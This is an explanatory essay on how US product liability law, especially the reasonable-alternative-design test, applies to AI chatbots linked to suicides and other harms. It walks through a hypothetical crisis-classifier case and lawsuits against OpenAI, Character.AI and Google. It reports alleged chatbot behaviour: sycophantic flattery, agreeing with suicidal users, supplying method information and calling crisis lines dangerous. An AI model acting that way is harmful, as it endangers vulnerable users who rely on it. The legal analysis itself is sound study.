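# Can courts judge whether an AI safety measure was a reasonable alternative design?

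## What a court has to decide when an AI system is said to be defectively designed

Product liability is the branch of US law that lets people recover money from the company that made or sold a product that injured them. It developed around cars, drugs, machinery and household goods, but since 2024 injured users and bereaved families have also brought such claims against the makers of AI chatbots. In much of the country, a plaintiff (the person who sues) cannot win a claim of bad design just by showing that the product caused serious harm. The plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer design that the maker could practicably have used and whose omission left the product not reasonably safe. This might be a wider base for a ladder, or a different training method or a guardrail for a chatbot. A guardrail is any measure inside or around an AI system that is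 meant to prevent harmful behaviour.

### Defects and fault

A manufacturing defect is a fault in one copy of a product, such as a bicycle that was designed properly but left the factory with a cracked fork. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design, as when every bicycle of a model has a fork too thin for its load. Failure to warn is a separate claim that the maker should have told buyers about a danger, or how to avoid it, and did not.

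Plaintiffs suing over chatbots mostly plead design defect and failure to warn. Manufacturing defect fits badly because, although a chatbot can give one person a dreadful reply and the next a sensible one, both are talking to the same trained model. The variation comes from how that model works rather than from an error in production.

Plaintiffs also plead both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the maker pays if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the maker was. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the maker took less care than a reasonable company would have. The difference is large in a case about a cracked fork but much smaller in design cases, because a jury deciding whether a design was reasonably safe weighs much the same choices as a jury deciding whether the engineers were careful. Under either theory, the plaintiff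 must prove but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defect or the carelessness.

### How a chatbot is built

A chatbot like ChatGPT uses a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody picks the value of any single parameter, because a training program adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions so that the correct tokens would have scored a little higher.

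The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on sample conversations and feedback. People, or another model, rate competing replies, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage. If raters like replies that agree with them, the model becomes flattering, a trait researchers call sycophancy.

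The developer adds other layers around the trained model. System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, such as an instruction to offer a helpline when self-harm comes up. A classifier is a separate model that scores messages for danger and can trigger a block, a warning or a fixed response. Other layers are ordinary product features, such as age checks, parental alerts and memory of past conversations. Programmers write most of these much like other software.

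When a message arrives, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the software samples straight from those probabilities, the chance of a whole reply with tokens t₁ to tₙ is the product of the steps:

P(reply) = p(t₁ | conversation) × p(t₂ | conversation, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | conversation, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

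Each factor depends on a vast number of parameters, so a lawyer will not find the line of source code that produced a given sentence. The same conversation can also end differently if it is run twice.

A claim that an AI system was defectively designed requires a comparison between two whole systems, say one with a classifier and one without. The plaintiff cannot point to a faulty line of code, but does not need to. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that AI products might not fit the usual arguments about defects and feasible alternatives. It quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses certain words over others. The suggestion seems only half right. The comparison can still be made, but this opacity makes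 it hard to settle by studying the design, so the parties have to run experiments, and much of the difficulty lies in doing so.

### The example case

A hypothetical case makes the steps of proof easier to follow. An adult with a history of depression, who lost a job a month ago, talks to a general-purpose chatbot for three hours one evening. The conversation starts with the job and gets darker. The user never mentions a plan, but late in the evening writes that everyone would be better off without them. The chatbot, whose tone has drifted towards the user's throughout the conversation, replies that the feeling makes sense and does not suggest any help. Two hours later the user attempts suicide and survives with a permanent injury.

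The developer has the full log of the conversation. It had no classifier for messages of this kind at the time, and it has since replaced that version of the model. The user sues and proposes an alternative design in which a classifier scores every message. If the score is above a set threshold, a fixed crisis response replaces the chatbot's reply. The response is a short text that gives a helpline number and urges the user to contact someone now.

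The parties agree on what the log contains but disagree about whether the classifier would have flagged that message, what the user would have done next, and how the same classifier would affect the many other people who write gloomy messages to a chatbot and are in no danger.

### From complaint to appeal

Product liability is mostly state law. A federal court that hears such a case between citizens of different states applies state law on defects and federal rules on procedure and evidence.

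The suit begins with the user's complaint, which sets out the facts and the legal claims. The developer will usually answer with a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge alone decides the motion and must assume that the facts in the complaint are true. This standard is easy to meet. In a case over the Uber app, Rulings.law's *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge tentatively held that the plaintiffs could go forward on strict liability with a bare allegation that the app was a "product", leaving the question of evidence for later.

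The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The user would want the old model, the developer's internal tests and any record of engineers discussing a crisis classifier, and the developer would want the user's medical history.

Jurors cannot judge a classifier from common experience, so both sides hire experts, and the judge decides whether their testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Federal judges do this under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. States have their own versions of these standards. The developer can then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the remaining evidence. If the judge has excluded the plaintiff's only expert on the alternative design, the plaintiff will often lose the case at this point.

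If the case survives, a jury decides the disputed facts and the judge instructs it on the law. The user must show that each element of the claim is "more likely than not" true, meaning its probability is above one half, but doesn't have to show this for all the elements together. If the evidence on any element is evenly balanced, the developer wins. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 70% chance that the design was defective and a 60% chance that such a defect caused the injury. That juror is only 42% sure of both, but would still find for the user under the usual instructions, which treat each element separately.

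The trial judge can set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached, and the loser can appeal. Appeal judges decide questions of law for themselves, but they do not retry the facts, and they generally overturn a ruling on expert testimony only if the trial judge abused their discretion. One trial judge's view of one expert can therefore strongly affect the outcome. Most civil suits settle before a verdict, which helps explain why courts have rarely ruled on the hard questions.

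### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability covers products but not services, so AI companies often begin by denying that they sell a product. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review. Rulings in the social media cases support both sides. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was more like a service. A federal judge in the same state declined to classify whole platforms as products or services and instead examined their features one by one.

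The leading chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversation with AI-generated personas on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's maker and Google in a federal court in Florida. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts the company's argument that strict liability does not apply to software because software is not a tangible good. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument and dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge dismissed that claim because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

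The judge distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists the alleged design flaws: characters with human mannerisms, no check on users' ages, no way to exclude indecent content and no reporting mechanism. The judge accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these flaws. Google stayed in the case as the maker of a component because Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology and infrastructure the app depended on.

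Most of those flaws concern ordinary features that a programmer could add or remove, which made the line fairly easy to draw. It is much harder to draw for a trained model, where the "design" consists of parameters and the only visible sign of a flaw is something the model wrote. Google has raised this problem in moving to dismiss a suit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a user of its Gemini chatbot who died by suicide. Google argues that the claims are framed as complaints about design but really rest on the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). The classifier in the example case would probably fall on the design side of the *Garcia* line, because it is a separate part that the developer could have added. A plaintiff whose alternative is a different training method would find it harder to show that the claim is about design.

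*Garcia* is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The ruling only decided a motion to dismiss, and the judge denied the defendants an early appeal. The parties later settled, so Garcia never had to prove that an age check or a plainer-spoken character would have saved her son.

Two other defences come before the design question. Companies argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech, though the *Garcia* judge was not prepared to hold this at that stage. They may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from claims over content that third parties supply. Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by attacking design features rather than content.

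### The docket in December 2026

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (docket number JCCP 5431). Coordination puts one judge in charge of the shared pretrial work. OpenAI supported the petition, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including Matthew Raine, whose suit sets out specific alternative designs. Murphy paused the cases until a coordination trial judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

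The lawyers who petitioned for coordination blamed these design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. The *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind the petition, describes the shared issue as whether GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a defective product. A court could answer that question once for many plaintiffs, but not the question of causation, because each plaintiff was injured in a different way.

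The facts vary widely in the newer suits, and each type of failure needs its own alternative design, with its own evidence. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A classifier that looks for explicit talk of self-harm might well miss those conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another California suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. A crisis classifier would not have helped there.

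Several more cases are in federal court:

- In *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a wrongful death suit in San Francisco, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case in favour of a similar state suit. Seeborg refused in April, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.
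- Families of people killed or injured in the February school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT was defective and, according to Michigan Public (2026), that OpenAI failed to report the shooter after her account was flagged for planning gun violence.
- In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman to plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has moved to dismiss, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
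- A North Carolina couple sued Google in November over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini on a school laptop. Besides defective design, they rely on California's new Companion Chatbot Law, as their lawyers explain in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026).

On 14 October eight state attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in the October suits is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A state that sues over deception generally has to prove that the company's statements were misleading, but does not have to propose a better chatbot. These cases may therefore bring out a good deal of evidence about OpenAI's safeguards without resolving whether a reasonable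 alternative design was available.

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's design was in fact defective, or on whether an expert may tell a jury that a different design would have been safer. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) lists injury, causation and feasible alternative design as the traditional principles that still limit these claims, and advises AI companies to prepare for disputes over experts.

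## The legal test for a reasonable alternative design

The phrase "reasonable alternative design" comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement sets out judge-made law as numbered rules with official comments. It does not bind a state's courts unless they or the legislature adopt it, and several states have refused to adopt this one.

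### Section 2(b) and comment f

Section 2(b) contains the rule on design, which the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Bifolck v. Philip Morris, Inc.* (2016) quotes in full. The plaintiff has to prove that:

1. the product posed a foreseeable risk of harm;
2. the maker, or someone earlier in the supply chain, could have reduced or avoided that risk by adopting a different design;
3. the different design was a reasonable one; and
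4. its omission made the product not reasonably safe.

An engineer can make almost any product safer by making it slower, more expensive or less useful. Much of the argument in a design case is therefore about the last two points. Under Comment f, a court may consider the size and probability of the foreseeable harm, the warnings that came with the product, and what consumers expected of it, including expectations that marketing created. It may weigh these against the alternative's likely effects on production costs, durability, maintenance, repair, appearance and the range of products that consumers can choose from.

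Most of the factors on this list apply to chatbots, though they fit a physical product such as a lawnmower better. Production cost becomes the cost of running a second model on every message, and maintenance becomes retuning a classifier as slang changes. The range of choice matters if some adults want a chatbot that will discuss despair without referring them to a crisis line.

Under comment f, an alternative design that would have saved the plaintiff still fails if it would have created other dangers at least as great. *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), by Aaron Twerski and James Henderson, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement, gives an example from Illinois. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford*, a drunk driver hit a Ford Escort from behind at high speed, and the Escort's driver died after his seat collapsed backwards. Ford had evidence that a yielding seat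 was safer for other drivers in other kinds of crash, and might have protected a passenger in the back. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial so that a jury could weigh this evidence. A crisis classifier raises the same kind of question if its fixed response drives some people away from the only conversation they were willing to have.

Henderson and Twerski (2001) explain in *Drug Designs Are Different* that courts applying section 2(b) routinely consider alternative designs that nobody has yet marketed, and can find a product's design defective even if some group of users would rationally prefer it. So the developer in the example case could not win just by showing that no rival had a crisis classifier or that some users liked the chatbot as it was.

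Under comment f, a plaintiff also doesn't always need an expert. The comment illustrates this with a soft toy whose hard plastic buttons a small child could pull off and choke on. A jury can see without an expert that the maker should have made the buttons part of the fabric. The user in the example case would still need an expert.

### Comparing margins

In drafting section 2(b), Twerski and Henderson wanted to put Learned Hand's formula for negligence into plain words. Hand was a federal appeals judge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, he reasoned that a person who skips a precaution is careless if

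B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. In this simple form, the formula treats the precaution as removing the whole risk. A safer design usually removes only part of the risk, and it may make the product less useful or create a new danger. For a design case the comparison becomes

C + U + N < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Here C is the added cost of the alternative, U is the usefulness it takes away, N is the expected harm from any new danger, and P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of harm under the original and the alternative design. The law requires the alternative when the left side is smaller.

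Suppose a wider base adds $3 to the cost of each ladder and makes it harder to store, which the average buyer would pay $2 to avoid. It cuts the chance of a serious fall over the ladder's life from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the average loss from such a fall is $500,000. The wider base costs $5 per ladder in total and removes $10 of expected harm, so the maker should have used it. If it cut the chance only to 2.5 in 100,000, it would remove $2.50 of expected harm, and the narrow ladder would pass the test. No jury has to do this arithmetic, and a later section looks at how well anyone could do it for a chatbot.

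The ladder's total usefulness is not part of the calculation. A developer therefore gains little by proving that its chatbot helps many people, because only the help the classifier would take away counts, and the classifier would leave most of it in place. Similarly, the user gains little from evidence of widespread harm if the classifier would have prevented hardly any of it.

Twerski and Henderson contrast this marginal comparison with an aggregate one, in which a court asks whether a whole category of product does more harm than good. They wanted courts to avoid the aggregate comparison. Alcoholic drinks are dangerous, for example, but removing the alcohol would spoil them for the majority who do not abuse them, and they thought a legislature should decide whether such a product stays on sale. Comment e makes a narrow exception for designs so dangerous and so useless that no alternative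 need be shown. Its example is a novelty cigar that explodes in the smoker's face. As of 2009, Twerski and Henderson had found no court that had used the comment to condemn a category of product.

### How the states differ

In 2009, Twerski and Henderson counted 25 states that clearly required proof of an alternative design, five of them by statute. They were not neutral, since they were assessing the success of their own rule. The Connecticut Supreme Court declined to attempt a count because lawyers on each side classify the same states differently.

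In Texas, one of the five, section 82.005 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the plaintiff to prove that there was a safer alternative design and that the defect was a "producing cause" of the injury. The alternative must be one that would, in reasonable probability, have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk "without substantially impairing the product's utility". It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control. In *Smith v. Louisville Ladder* (2001), which Twerski and Henderson cite, a federal appeals court applying Texas law reversed a jury verdict because the plaintiff's expert had never evaluated the risks of the proposed alternative. An expert who measured how many crises a classifier catches, but not how it affects other users, would face the same objection.

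Louisiana has come closest to writing Hand's formula into a statute. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Unreasonably dangerous in design* (2021), which dates from 1988, the plaintiff must prove that an alternative capable of preventing the damage existed when the product left the maker's control. The plaintiff must also prove that the likelihood and gravity of the damage outweighed the maker's burden of adopting the alternative and any loss of utility. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Manufacturer knowledge, design feasibility and burden of proof* (2023), the maker has a defence if it proves that it could not have known of the danger or of the alternative, or that the alternative was not feasible at the time.

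California has had two tests since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff shows that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff only has to prove that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers.

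*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) narrowed the first of these tests, the consumer-expectations test. According to the opinion in Open Casebook's *Class 9*, the driver claimed that defects in her car let the left front wheel break free in a collision, collapse backwards and smash the floor into her feet, while General Motors blamed the force of the crash. The California Supreme Court reserved the test for cases in which users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety. A car that explodes while idling at a stoplight would qualify, but drivers have no everyday experience of how a wheel should behave in a particular collision. The line is not sharp. Twerski and Henderson point to two California appeals over airbags with similar facts, in which one court let the plaintiff use the test and the other did not.

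Connecticut's highest court refused to require plaintiffs to prove a reasonable alternative design in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997). It thought the requirement would force them to hire experts even where a jury could infer a defect from the circumstances, and that a product can be unreasonably dangerous even if nobody knows how to make it safer. In *Bifolck*, a cigarette case, the court kept that position but required plaintiffs to declare their theory in advance. They can argue that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, that the risk so clearly exceeds the product's usefulness that an informed consumer would not buy it, or both. They do not have to prove that the harm was foreseeable, which could matter a good deal for AI systems that fail in ways their makers did not expect. The Florida Supreme Court also rejected the Restatement's approach, in *Aubin v. Union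 Carbide* (2015), as inconsistent with the purpose of strict liability.

Twerski and Henderson think these courts are confused. They argue that if a product's risks outweigh its usefulness, the maker either should have designed it better or should not have sold it at all. American courts refuse to find that a product should not have been sold at all, so every real case must depend on an alternative design. They add that no plaintiff in a reported Connecticut case had reached a jury on an ordinary design claim without an alternative design, and that even the plaintiff in *Potter* had proved several.

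The Connecticut court answered in *Bifolck* that reported appeals are a poor sample for inferring a general rule. It also called the argument that juries need an alternative design as an objective standard circular, because this assumes that a product cannot be unsafe unless someone can make it safer. Clune (2024) objects that under the Restatement, judges can end a case at summary judgment, so juries never weigh the factors.

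Twerski and Henderson are probably right about what wins cases. But the Connecticut court also worried that the Restatement would protect novel products that have no alternative yet. That concern is serious for AI, because a new kind of system may reach millions of users before anyone has built a guardrail against its particular failures.

### The example case in Texas, California and Connecticut

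Suppose the user in the example case proves that a crisis classifier was feasible, that it would have flagged the message, and that the fixed response would probably have prevented the suicide attempt. The experts disagree about how many harmless conversations the classifier would interrupt, and the jury cannot tell who is right.

In Texas the user loses, because the user had to prove that the classifier would not have substantially impaired the chatbot's usefulness. In California the user wins, because the developer has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, and evenly balanced evidence does not meet that burden. In Connecticut, under *Bifolck*, a plaintiff can get to the jury by proving that the alternative was technically and economically feasible and would have reduced or avoided the harm, so the gap in the evidence on other users would not keep the case from the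 jury. The user would still have to persuade the jury that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous without the classifier.

If the judge excludes the user's expert, leaving no evidence of any alternative, the Texas claim fails. In Connecticut, the user can still argue that the chatbot's risks clearly exceeded its usefulness, but the court said that the more useful a product is, the greater the risk must be for the claim to succeed. That argument would be weaker against a general-purpose chatbot that people use for homework, code and letters than against an app that does little except keep lonely teenagers talking.

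In California the user could try the consumer-expectations test and argue that ordinary people expect a chatbot not to agree with someone who says that others would be better off without them. The developer would reply, citing *Soule*, that ordinary people don't know how reliably a language model can recognise danger in a message that mentions no plan. A judge could accept either argument. The user could also rely on the shifted burden under the risk-utility test, but would first have to prove that the design caused the injury. When the complaint is that a safety measure was missing, this is hard to prove without evidence of what would have happened with the measure in place.

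If the jury cannot tell whether the user would have called the helpline or attempted suicide anyway, the user has not proved causation and loses in all three states.

### When the alternative had to be feasible

Section 2 of the Restatement, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, applies to the product as it was "at the time of sale or distribution". The Texas and Louisiana statutes refer to the time the product left the maker's control. According to Twerski and Henderson, most American courts do not hold a maker responsible for knowledge that was unavailable at the time of sale, though a small minority do.

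The date a ladder left its manufacturer's control is easy to find. But a chatbot runs on servers the developer owns or rents, so it never leaves the developer's control in the ordinary sense. The developer may change the system instructions on Tuesday and a classifier on Thursday, and the user gets both changes without doing anything.

Lawyers could argue for at least three dates on which to judge feasibility: the day the user opened an account, the day the developer released the version that wrote the reply, and the day of the conversation. Suppose these fell in January, April and September, and crisis classifiers first became practical in June. The alternative was then feasible only on the day of the conversation, so the claim would fail if the court chose either earlier date.

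The day of the conversation seems the most sensible choice, because the developer supplied the reply then and could have changed the system that morning. The developer could fairly object that treating each message as a new sale would oblige it to adopt every new safety method at once, before anyone had tested it. A court could answer by asking what the developer could practicably have had running by September, allowing time for testing. In Texas, the user might succeed even with the April date, because the statute counts "reasonably achievable" scientific knowledge as well as existing knowledge, and the developer might have been able to build a classifier itself. Separate rules of evidence apply to the developer's later replacement of the model.

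### When the alternative is a different product

A plaintiff cannot meet the requirement by pointing to a different product. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court said that a motorcycle would be safer with two more wheels and a cab, but would no longer be a motorcycle. Bexis, who blogs about drug and medical device cases from the defence side, has collected many similar rulings. Judges have held that surgery without bone screws is not an alternative design for a bone screw, that liquid infant formula is not an alternative design for powdered formula, and that the alternative to a cigarette must also be a cigarette.

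Hoffman (2016) describes a Massachusetts case about a 17-year-old who died of a blood clot in the lung three months after starting to use a contraceptive patch. Her mother proposed the contraceptive pill as the safer alternative. The court held that the two were fundamentally different because they deliver the drug in different ways. Hoffman explains that the mother needed to show the makers could feasibly have produced a patch with less oestrogen, or one otherwise less likely to cause fatal clots.

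This limit partly repeats the balance, because if an alternative takes away what people bought the product for, the lost usefulness, U, will nearly always exceed the harm removed. Having a separate rule lets a judge end the case without hearing evidence on the balance. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how one describes the product.

Requiring a chatbot to refuse all emotional conversation would remove the whole point of a companion app, making it a different product, much as adding a cab to a motorcycle would. A general-purpose chatbot with the same restriction could still write code and explain tax forms, so it is arguably the same product without one of its uses. If so, the proposal would not be ruled out as a different product, but it would probably fail the risk-utility balance. It would turn away people who are bereaved, newly divorced or nervous about an exam, while a classifier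 could protect many of the people in danger with much less loss of usefulness.

Advertising can help or hurt the developer. A company that sold its chatbot as a friend to confide in could plausibly argue that emotional talk is essential to the product, but its advertising would also have raised customers' expectations. Twerski and Henderson recount *Castro v. QVC Network*, in which a shopping channel advertised a roasting pan for a 25-pound turkey and a buyer burned herself because the handles were too small for that weight. The pan may have been fine for smaller meals, but a federal appeals court held that a jury should have considered whether it was defective for the advertised use.

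Adding the crisis classifier plainly leaves the chatbot the same product. It is less clear whether changing the training method does. Courts have reasoned that a drug with a different molecule is a different drug, and a developer might argue that a model with different parameters is likewise a different product. The analogy looks weak, because developers regularly put a new model behind the same product name and customers still treat it as the same chatbot.

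### Can courts judge design choices at all?

James Henderson once doubted that courts should judge alternative designs. His 1973 article *Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices* distinguished accidental design errors, such as a miscalculated load on a bolt, from choices engineers make knowingly when they trade safety against cost, weight, appearance and convenience. In a conscious choice, each feature depends on the others. Thicker roof pillars protect a car's occupants in a rollover, but they block the driver's view and add weight, which affects braking and fuel use.

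Henderson called such problems "polycentric", a word he borrowed from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. A trial works well when the parties can argue the issues one at a time and in order, which a polycentric problem does not allow. Henderson argued that without a safety standard from a legislature or a regulator, a court would in effect be redesigning the product, a job trials are not suited to.

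*Design Defects* mentions the objection that courts displace engineering and managerial judgements, and responds that courts around the country now regularly rule on product designs. This shows that courts are willing to judge designs, but not that they do it well.

A better reply comes from section 2(b), which Henderson later helped to draft. Under this rule, a court compares the design the maker sold with one the plaintiff has named, and does not have to find the best design. Features that the two designs share don't affect the comparison. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (Purvis and Bailey, 2015) describes a Colorado case about a helmet worn in a snowboarding accident. The expert testified only that the shell could have been harder and the liner softer, without proposing any combination of materials, and the judge ruled for the maker. If the expert had specified an alternative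 helmet, the court would only have had to compare it with the one sold. Without that alternative, the court would have had to design a helmet itself to rule for the plaintiff, which is what Henderson feared.

This reply works well for the crisis classifier, because the developer can add it without changing the trained model, and its side effects come mostly from the messages it flags. The reply works less well for a different training method, which can change how the whole model behaves. Training a chatbot to flatter people less might also change how it answers medical questions or how often it refuses harmless requests. The court would still have only two systems to compare, but across everything people use them for. Henderson's objection therefore still largely applies to claims about training, unless the experts have tested both models widely enough to find the side effects that matter.

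## Where an alternative AI design can come from

A plaintiff who names an alternative design has to show that it existed or that the developer could have built it in time. This is easiest when the developer has run the safer design itself, and harder when the evidence comes from another company, a separate component or an expert's own proposal. For some failures, nobody knows of a safer design. Even when an alternative is easy to find, it may be poor evidence that the harm would have been avoided.

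### The developer's earlier version

If an earlier version of a chatbot was safer, the developer can hardly argue that a safer design was not feasible. The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem came from the reward signals used to rate the model's replies during fine-tuning. These signals measure, for example, whether a reply is correct, safe and popular with users, and the developer decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and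 urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version, so the company went ahead even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and it changed the system instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

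Suppose the new version's replies harmed someone on the Saturday. The plaintiff's expert would show that the public had used the previous version until that week and that OpenAI could restore it in a day. OpenAI could answer that the update combined several improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data, and that nobody has established which change caused the flattery. But the plaintiff can propose the whole previous version as the alternative, so the expert does not have to find the cause. Losing the improvements still counts against this alternative, but users had managed without them until a few days before.

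Matthew and Maria Raine, the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, rely on an earlier rule rather than an earlier model as their alternative design. Their son Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with guidelines under which ChatGPT should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

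The old rule is good evidence that OpenAI had considered having the model refuse. It is weaker evidence of a working alternative, because a guideline affects the model only through training. Developers use it to decide which sample replies to reward, and the model learns to refuse from those examples, more or less reliably. OpenAI never released GPT-4o with the 2022 rule, so the Raines' expert would have to show how GPT-4o would have behaved if trained with it.

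The two sides could also disagree about what the rule covered. The Raines read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote refers to content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was never meant to turn away a person who was simply in despair. That argument would help OpenAI in the example case, where the user only expresses a feeling, but much less in *Raine*, where the parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son technical information about methods, which the old rule plainly covered.

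Kristie Carrier's *Complaint* (2026) concerns her 24-year-old daughter Alice, who died by suicide in July 2025. Carrier alleges that in March 2024 ChatGPT answered Alice's suicidal messages by recommending a helpline and people she trusted, whereas in 2025 it agreed with her that crisis lines could be dangerous. This makes the older model a plausible alternative. But Alice's messages differed between the two years, and the 2025 model, GPT-4o, also gave her a crisis number at times, so an expert would have to test both models on the same messages. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 would not help Carrier, since Alice died after it was restored.

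### The developer's later version

OpenAI has added several kinds of safeguard since Adam Raine's death. One is routing, in which software picks the model that will answer. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chooses a model for each message and that the switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

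Another safeguard is an age check. In October OpenAI (2025) described a system that would predict which users are under 18 and move them to a more protected version. It would not help an adult like the user in the example case.

The largest change was an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. OpenAI also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, a mild relative of the session limit, which would pause or end a chat after a set time. The company estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common across three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis, self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025)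 gives further scores for the same update. The results for self-harm are:

| What OpenAI measured | Older model | Who or what scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | OpenAI's own estimate | 65% fewer replies below standard |
| 630 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | Earlier GPT-5 | Automated grader | Compliant replies rose from 77% to 91% |
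| Standard test on self-harm intent | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Grader model | Acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% |
| Standard test on self-harm instructions | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Grader model | Acceptable replies rose from 80.5% to 89.0% |

Failures fell by 61% in the automated test on difficult conversations, from 23% to 9%, and by 47% and 44% in the two standard tests. An expert could therefore honestly give a jury quite different figures for the same update.

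Adam Raine and Alice Carrier both used GPT-4o, and only the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. The headline figure of 65% therefore has little bearing on their cases, and the 52% comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were hard. All these figures measure replies, not injuries. A later section discusses how far a court could trust them.

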